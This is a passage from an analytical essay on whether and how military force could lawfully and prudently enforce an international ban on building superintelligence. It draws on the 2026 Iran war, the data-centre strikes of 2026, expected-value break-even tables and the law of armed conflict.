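Every new exception to the ban on force could also make ordinary wars more likely. In *The Internationalists* (2017), the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro estimate that between 1816 and 1928 an average state had a 1.33 per cent chance each year of suffering a conquest, or about once in 75 years. After 1948 the chance was 0.17 per cent, or about once in 600 years. They attribute much of the decline to the outlawing of war. Nuclear weapons, trade and American power probably helped too, but even if the law explains only part of the decline, weakening it could lead to many more conquests.

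Governments use one another's exceptions to the rules on force to justify their own. When Vladimir Putin announced the full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he cited NATO's bombing of Belgrade and the Western wars in Iraq and Libya. He would presumably have invaded without those examples, but they may have made it easier for other governments to stay neutral.

Lawyers have argued for decades about how much damage such precedents do. In 1970 Thomas Franck asked who had killed Article 2(4), the UN Charter's ban on force, and blamed states that had stretched its exceptions to cover almost any use of force. Louis Henkin replied the following year that reports of its death were greatly exaggerated, because governments still took the rule into account even when they broke it. The International Court of Justice took a view closer to Henkin's in 1986, when it ruled against the United States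 for mining Nicaragua's harbours and arming rebels there. It held that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to one of the rule's own exceptions.

That is true only while the exceptions keep their meaning. If the Security Council authorised a strike on a data centre, the ban on force would be no weaker. A strike that the attackers admitted was illegal, and paid compensation for, would weaken it somewhat. Calling the destruction of a peaceful project self-defence, as the If Anyone Builds It draft does, would weaken it most, because every state could use the new meaning against its own enemies. The draft should drop that claim, even though some strikes would then have no legal excuse.

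Supporters of enforcement can reply that the ban on using force is already weakening. States have bombed one another's nuclear sites for decades with no treaty to authorise it, so supporters can say that enforcement should be compared with a world in which frightened governments attack whenever they choose. This is a good reply if the treaty replaces those attacks, which requires its members to give up acting alone. MIRI's draft lets each member decide for itself, so it might only give governments another excuse to attack. Requiring a council's approval would fix much of this, if members waited for it.

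### Hiding and hurrying

Governments that expect an attack may hide the work, as Iraq did after Osirak, or shut out inspectors, as Iran has done. They may also hurry, which is especially dangerous when the technology could escape its builder's control.

Suppose a government expects a 3 per cent chance of a strike each month until its AI project is finished. If the work takes two years, the project has about a 48 per cent chance of surviving. By skipping safety tests and finishing in one year, the government could raise this to about 69 per cent. If the monthly chance of a strike were 30 per cent, even the rushed project would have only about a 1 per cent chance of surviving, and the government might give up. A weak threat can therefore be worse than none, because it can push a government to skip safety tests but not to abandon the project.

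Enforcers might also act too hastily. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises on how the American government should respond to a foreign AGI project. Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures exist partly to catch mistakes. One reader of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* worried that Hendrycks and colleagues could create a self-fulfilling prophecy by describing the sabotage they favoured as inevitable. If each side believes the other will attack its data centres, both have a reason to prepare attacks of their own.

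India and Pakistan have partly addressed the problem of hidden sites. In 1988, after years of Pakistani fears of an Indian raid, they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those installations every January. Either country could leave a secret site off its list, but the agreement gives each a reason to declare its other sites.

A treaty on superintelligence could make a similar promise to states that had not joined. Members would agree never to attack a data centre that its owner had declared and opened to continuous inspection, as long as inspectors could stop any forbidden run. A hidden site would then be less safe than a declared one, which reverses the usual incentive to hide. The promise would also help governments that want AI only for medicine or business, since they could prove this without signing a treaty they distrusted.

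It would do much less to stop a government determined to build superintelligence, because such a government could not accept those inspections. That government might still decide it was safest to finish before anyone noticed. Export controls can slow it down, and a believable offer to leave it alone if it stops gives it a way out. But as long as the coalition keeps force as a last resort, some builders will have a reason to race against the coalition.

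### When the enforcers break the rules

Most of these safeguards depend on powerful states obeying judgments against themselves. The United States, which had helped create the Court, withdrew from the Nicaragua case before the Court ruled, then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. The Court had no way to make it pay.

A treaty can make this harder by holding money in advance and giving other members a right to impose sanctions, but it cannot make the United States or China as easy to punish as a small country. Each would be restrained mainly by the other, and only while they remained rivals of roughly equal strength.

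That balance would end if one of them secretly built a superintelligence while closing everyone else's projects. It would already have the chips and the engineers, and its role as an enforcer would make its interest in other countries' research look innocent. Inspectors should therefore enter the enforcers' own laboratories first and watch them most closely. If either country refused, other states would have good reason not to give it the power to bomb another country's laboratories.

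## If enforcement is justified in principle, how should a particular intervention be judged?

Even if force can be justified in principle, each attack needs its own judgment. A coalition that had stopped its own projects and let inspectors into its laboratories could still bomb the wrong building, or attack a site that another week of talks would have closed.

### Accepting the rule and opposing the attack

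Most people think the police may shoot a hostage-taker who is about to kill someone. They can still condemn an officer who fires into a crowd, or who fires after the hostage-taker has surrendered, because the permission to shoot has conditions. The permission to use preventive force also has conditions, and it does not justify an intervention that fails them.

Legality is also a separate matter, since a lawful attack can still be foolish. Charles Dunlap, who defends the 2026 attack on Iran in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran*, calls its strategic sense "a rather different question" from its lawfulness.

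Critics doubt that governments can judge a particular attack separately from the principle, because the leaders who want the attack usually decide whether it meets the conditions. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, argued in *When is it right to fight?* (2004) that the attacking country is in effect the only judge of whether a threat exists. Once preventive force is respectable, governments stop debating whether they may attack and instead debate whether a particular enemy is dangerous enough, and they easily persuade themselves that it is.

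Something like this has happened in the law of war. American military lawyers hold that an army may attack industries that merely sustain an enemy's war effort, for example by earning the money that pays for it. According to the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Power Infrastructure under International Humanitarian Law*, most states and experts reject this view, partly because malevolent states will exploit it, as Russia appears to be doing when it bombs Ukraine's power stations.

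Governments also abuse the right of self-defence, but hardly anyone wants to abolish it. The critics have a strong argument for taking the decision away from the attacker, and for counting imitation by other states among the harms of any attack, but they have not shown that every attack would be wrong. The risk of abuse is also a reason to settle the criteria for judging an attack beforehand, so that a government cannot fit them to a target it has already chosen.

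### Five questions

The United Nations panel of 2004, of which Evans was a member, wrote a set of such questions for the Security Council:

- **Seriousness of threat:** Is the threatened harm clear and serious enough to justify force?
- **Proper purpose:** Is the main purpose to stop that threat, whatever other motives the attackers have?
- **Last resort:** Has the Council explored every non-military option, and are there reasonable grounds for thinking that none would succeed?
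- **Proportional means:** Are the scale, length and intensity of the attack the minimum needed?
- **Balance of consequences:** Does the attack have a reasonable chance of success, and are its consequences unlikely to be worse than those of doing nothing?

The panel wanted the Council and the General Assembly to adopt these criteria, and individual governments to subscribe to them. Governments left them out of the 2005 World Summit agreement, so the criteria have never been binding.

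A critic writing for the Hoover Institution called the panel's approach "old-style Platonic idealism" that ignored the incentives states respond to. But a government that answers the panel's questions badly may find it harder to recruit allies, which is also an incentive, although no list of questions will stop a government that is determined to fight. The panel itself expected its guidelines only to make agreement more likely, and said they would not work with "push-button predictability".

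One of the panel's assumptions fits AI badly. The panel argued that if the Council declines to act against a threat that is not imminent, there is by definition time to try persuasion, deterrence and containment, and then to reconsider force. That is true of most nuclear programmes, but a superintelligence project might pass the point where anyone could stop it before the danger looked imminent.

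### Iran, February 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and the threat they cited was serious. According to a *New York Times* report that Dunlap quotes, Iran had been within days of making bomb-grade uranium before the first attacks in June 2025. It could also have converted its 60 per cent enriched uranium to metal and used it in a crude bomb about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. But the 2025 strikes had wrecked Iran's known enrichment plants, and no government had published proof that Iran had decided to build a weapon.

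The purpose of the attack is much harder to defend. Ed Carr, the deputy editor of *The Economist*, counted five American reasons for the war: Iran's nuclear programme, its missiles, its violence against its own people, regime change, and a reckoning with history going back to the 1979 hostage crisis. The panel's criteria allow several motives as long as stopping the threat comes first, but it is unclear which motive came first in this case. The attackers killed Iran's supreme leader and did fairly little new damage to the main nuclear sites, which were already in ruins. Much of the effort was directed at Iran's missiles and drones. Rebecca Grant, a military analyst whom Dunlap quotes, wrote that the campaign against them required strikes on almost 2,000 points in the first few days.

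Unclear aims also make it hard to know when to stop. Unlike a campaign to disable centrifuges, which can end once they stop working, a campaign to settle historical grievances has no obvious end.

Negotiations were still going on, with technical talks due in Vienna the following week. The attackers may have believed that Iran was stalling, and the panel did not expect governments to negotiate indefinitely. But the American case for urgency does not explain why the attack had to happen then. Even if Marco Rubio was right that Iran would be impossible to attack within about 18 months, the United States could have negotiated for several more months and still attacked in time. Iran would have kept building missiles during the talks, but that was a reason to set a deadline for them.

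On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, called it the deadliest reported strike of the war. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that it killed about 120 children. American officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI.

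Terrible mistakes are predictable when an air force strikes more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, because analysts have little time to check each one. One such mistake does not prove that the whole campaign used too much force, but planners should expect a few buildings on a list that long to be schools or homes, and should count the expected deaths before they start. The American strike of June 2025, which hit only nuclear sites, gave analysts far fewer buildings to check.

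The American government has also been slow to explain what went wrong. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that an investigation began in March and that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the attack. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them in late November. If a coalition handled its mistakes this way, other governments could not tell an honest error from a reckless one.

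The consequences so far look worse than those of waiting. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* recounts that Iran fired hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring countries. This spread the war to states that had not attacked Iran. Inspectors also lost access to nearly all the nuclear sites they had still been able to visit. The attackers could have foreseen both outcomes, since Iran had also retaliated and shut out inspectors in June 2025. They can fairly reply that Iran has lost many of its missiles and that nobody knows what it would have done with another year.

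The attack therefore fails the tests of purpose and last resort, and probably those of means and consequences too. Force against an Iranian bomb might still be right in other circumstances. If inspectors had found Iran assembling warheads, talks had collapsed, and the Council had approved a raid on the assembly workshop alone, someone who condemned the war of 2026 could consistently have supported that raid.

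### A data centre in North Korea

Yudkowsky's example in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* is a closer test of the proposal, because the strike would enforce an agreed ban. Suppose the United States and China have warned North Korea to shut down its secret data centre, and it has refused.

The coalition would know that it wanted only to destroy the data centre, but Kim Jong Un might not. He has seen Iran's leader killed in a war fought partly over a nuclear programme. He might take missiles over North Korea as an attempt on his own life and fire his nuclear weapons while he still could. Yudkowsky mentions one account of how war broke out in 1939, in which Hitler read Britain's warnings without a diplomat to explain them and mistook their polite wording for a willingness to compromise. A warning to Kim would have to state bluntly that the data centre, and nothing else, was the target. Kim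 would be more likely to believe it if it came from China, his main ally.

China could also do a lot without force. It accounts for most of North Korea's trade and supplies much of its oil, and a large data centre would need a great deal of electricity in a country that has little to spare.

If all of that failed, the coalition would have to weigh a possible nuclear war against possible extinction. In the interview with Soares, Bateman called it "cold logic" to prefer the death of half the world to the death of all of it. The choice is harder when neither disaster is certain. The following calculations use invented numbers, only to show how the two risks could be compared.

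Let p be the chance that the project, if nobody attacks it, kills all 8 billion people. Suppose a strike would cut that chance by only a fifth, because North Korea might rebuild the site or might already have moved the work. Suppose the strike also carries a 5 per cent risk of a war that kills 500 million people, because other nuclear powers join in or smoke from burning cities ruins harvests elsewhere. North Korea's bombs alone would probably kill far fewer.

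The strike's expected death toll is 5 per cent of 500 million, or 25 million. The expected number of lives saved is p × 1/5 × 8 billion, or p × 1.6 billion. In expectation, the strike therefore saves more lives than it takes if p, the danger from the project, is above about 1.6 per cent. If the strike would cut the danger by only a fiftieth rather than a fifth, the expected number of lives saved falls to p × 160 million, and p would have to be above about 16 per cent.

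The next table gives the break-even point for other invented inputs, always with a war that kills 500 million.

| How much the strike cuts the danger | 5% risk of war | 20% risk of war | 50% risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| By half | 0.6% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| By a fifth | 1.6% | 6.3% | 16% |
| By a fiftieth | 16% | 63% | Never |

In the bottom right corner, the strike would cause more deaths than it prevented even if the project were certain to kill everyone. So even someone convinced that superintelligence is deadly has to ask whether bombing would make much difference. It might make very little if North Korea had copied its system to another site, or if a rival was about to finish a similar one.

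Passing the break-even point is also too easy a test, because it compares the strike only with doing nothing. Suppose a Chinese oil embargo would cut the danger by a tenth and carry a 0.5 per cent risk of the same war. If the project had a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, the strike would on average prevent 7 million more deaths than it caused. The embargo would prevent 13.5 million more than it caused, so the coalition should choose the embargo.

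### What the sums leave out

In the sums, a death that the coalition causes counts the same as a death that it fails to prevent, but most people see a difference. A surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor to get organs for five dying patients, even though that would save four lives overall. North Korea would bear much of the blame if it answered the strike by destroying Seoul, but the coalition would bear some too.

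Soares says nobody would keep a bridge open if it had a 25 per cent chance of collapsing, and that AI companies should not gamble with humanity at such odds. A strike with a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war also gambles with other people's lives. Supporters can reply that the builder has already forced a gamble on everyone and that the coalition is only trying to improve the odds. That reply is good only when the danger is far above the break-even point, so the coalition should require the expected saving to exceed the expected cost by some margin. If it required a saving ten times the cost, to take an arbitrary number, a strike that cut the danger by a fifth would be acceptable only against a project with at least a 16 per cent chance of killing everyone.

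The estimates are also unreliable, and averaging them can give one alarmed person control of the decision. Suppose four advisers put the project's chance of killing everyone at 0.1 per cent and a fifth puts it at 50 per cent. The average is about 10 per cent, far above the 1.6 per cent at which the first strike breaks even. Yet by the other four advisers' figures, the strike would save 1.6 million lives and take 25 million. Averaging makes sense if all five are equally likely to be right, but a government can choose its advisers. A coalition should therefore check whether well-informed people who did not want the strike would still find it worthwhile.

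Finally, the calculations leave out how each decision would affect later cases. A strike based on strong evidence might persuade the next builder to obey, while one based on weak evidence might encourage nuclear-armed states to bomb one another's data centres on suspicion. If North Korea were left alone, other governments would learn that a nuclear arsenal exempts its owner from the ban. These effects could outweigh everything in the table, but nobody can estimate them reliably.

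### The data centres bombed in 2026

Governments bombed several data centres in 2026, for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone hit nearby. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. People in the Emirates could not use banking and food-delivery apps, and the centres were still not working normally ten days later.

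In late September, Russia began hitting data centres in Kyiv, some of them inside office buildings. One strike shut down a centre and interrupted several television channels, and some residents lost internet access, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). On the morning of 27 September, Russia hit another Kyiv data centre twice and injured three people, two of them children, according to President Zelensky's account in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes facility twice, injuring 3 including 2 children* (2026). The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) reported that a missile attack on 19 October destroyed a centre belonging to the telecoms company Datagroup, which cannot restore it. The wider attack on Kyiv that night killed one person and damaged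 a clinic and a school (Xinhua's *1 killed in Russian strikes on Ukrainian data center, military-industrial facilities* (2026)).

Ukraine's reply is the closest thing so far to the attack Yudkowsky imagined. On 8 October its drones set fire to a data centre in the Russian town of Sasovo that belongs to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. The building housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers for training AI. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* reported that nobody was hurt, so an attack can stop work at a training site without killing anyone.

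But the same building also ran ordinary services, and the fire disrupted email, a bank, a mobile phone company and the state railway. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) cites measurements showing that connectivity on Yandex's network fell to about 70 per cent of normal. Within days, drones had seriously damaged two more Yandex centres, and *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes major disruption to daily life across Russia.

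Customers' files in Yandex's cloud probably survived because the company keeps copies at several sites, and a trained AI model could survive the same way. Yandex may now spread its machines across smaller buildings, as the online retailer Wildberries did with its stock after Ukraine bombed its big warehouses.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law on starting a war is separate from the law on fighting one, which protects civilians on both sides no matter who was right to fight. Under the law on fighting, every object is either civilian, and so protected, or a military objective. According to Just Security, a data centre is a military objective only if its use or intended use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A contract between its owner and an army is not enough. An attacker in doubt must treat the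 building as civilian.

By this test, the attacks of 2026 are hard to defend on the reasons the attackers gave. Iranian state television claimed that Iran struck Amazon's centres "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, but an attacker has to know a target's role before it fires. Russia's defence ministry said that the Ukrainian centres handled military intelligence. They would be lawful targets if that were true of each one, but the ministry then posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox", which suggests that cutting off civilians was part of the aim. Ukraine called its strikes retaliation, but the treaty rule that Just Security quotes forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so Ukraine would have to show that the Yandex centres served Russia's armed forces.

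The test creates a serious problem for the proposal. If North Korea's army were training the system for war, the data centre would probably qualify as a military objective. But if a private company in a peaceful country were training a superintelligence to cure diseases, its data centre would contribute nothing to military action, so it would be a civilian object, however dangerous the system was. A treaty or Security Council resolution permitting force would not obviously change this, because the same targeting rules bind lawful and unlawful attackers. Anyone drafting such a permission should say which sites an enforcer may destroy, and on what evidence.

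Even when a target is lawful, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and the attacker must take every feasible precaution to reduce it. Lawyers disagree about how these rules apply to buildings that soldiers and civilians both use. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a target and do not count damage to any civilian servers inside as civilian harm. The Red Cross thinks the attacker must count it, and must use a narrower method, such as a cyberattack, if that would achieve the same result.

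On either view, an attacker has to consider foreseeable deaths outside the building. If a hospital depends on the data centre and patients would die without it, those deaths count, but the inconvenience of a broken banking app usually does not. It is hard to find out who depends on a data centre because operators seldom reveal whose services they run. A coalition that relied on satellite pictures would know how much heat a North Korean data centre gave off, but not whether a hospital in Pyongyang depended on the centre. UNIDIR also points out that cloud computing can spread a project's work across neutral states, so an attacker who wanted to stop all of it might have to widen the war.

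Governments can reduce these risks before a conflict begins. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) argue in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine how much danger civilians face in a war. A treaty on superintelligence could require its members to keep the largest AI training sites separate from the computers that serve hospitals, banks and emergency services. Inspectors could check this when they count the chips. A government outside the treaty might move a hospital's records into the forbidden data centre to discourage an attack. The coalition would still have to weigh the harm to patients when deciding whether to attack, even though that government had put them in danger on purpose.
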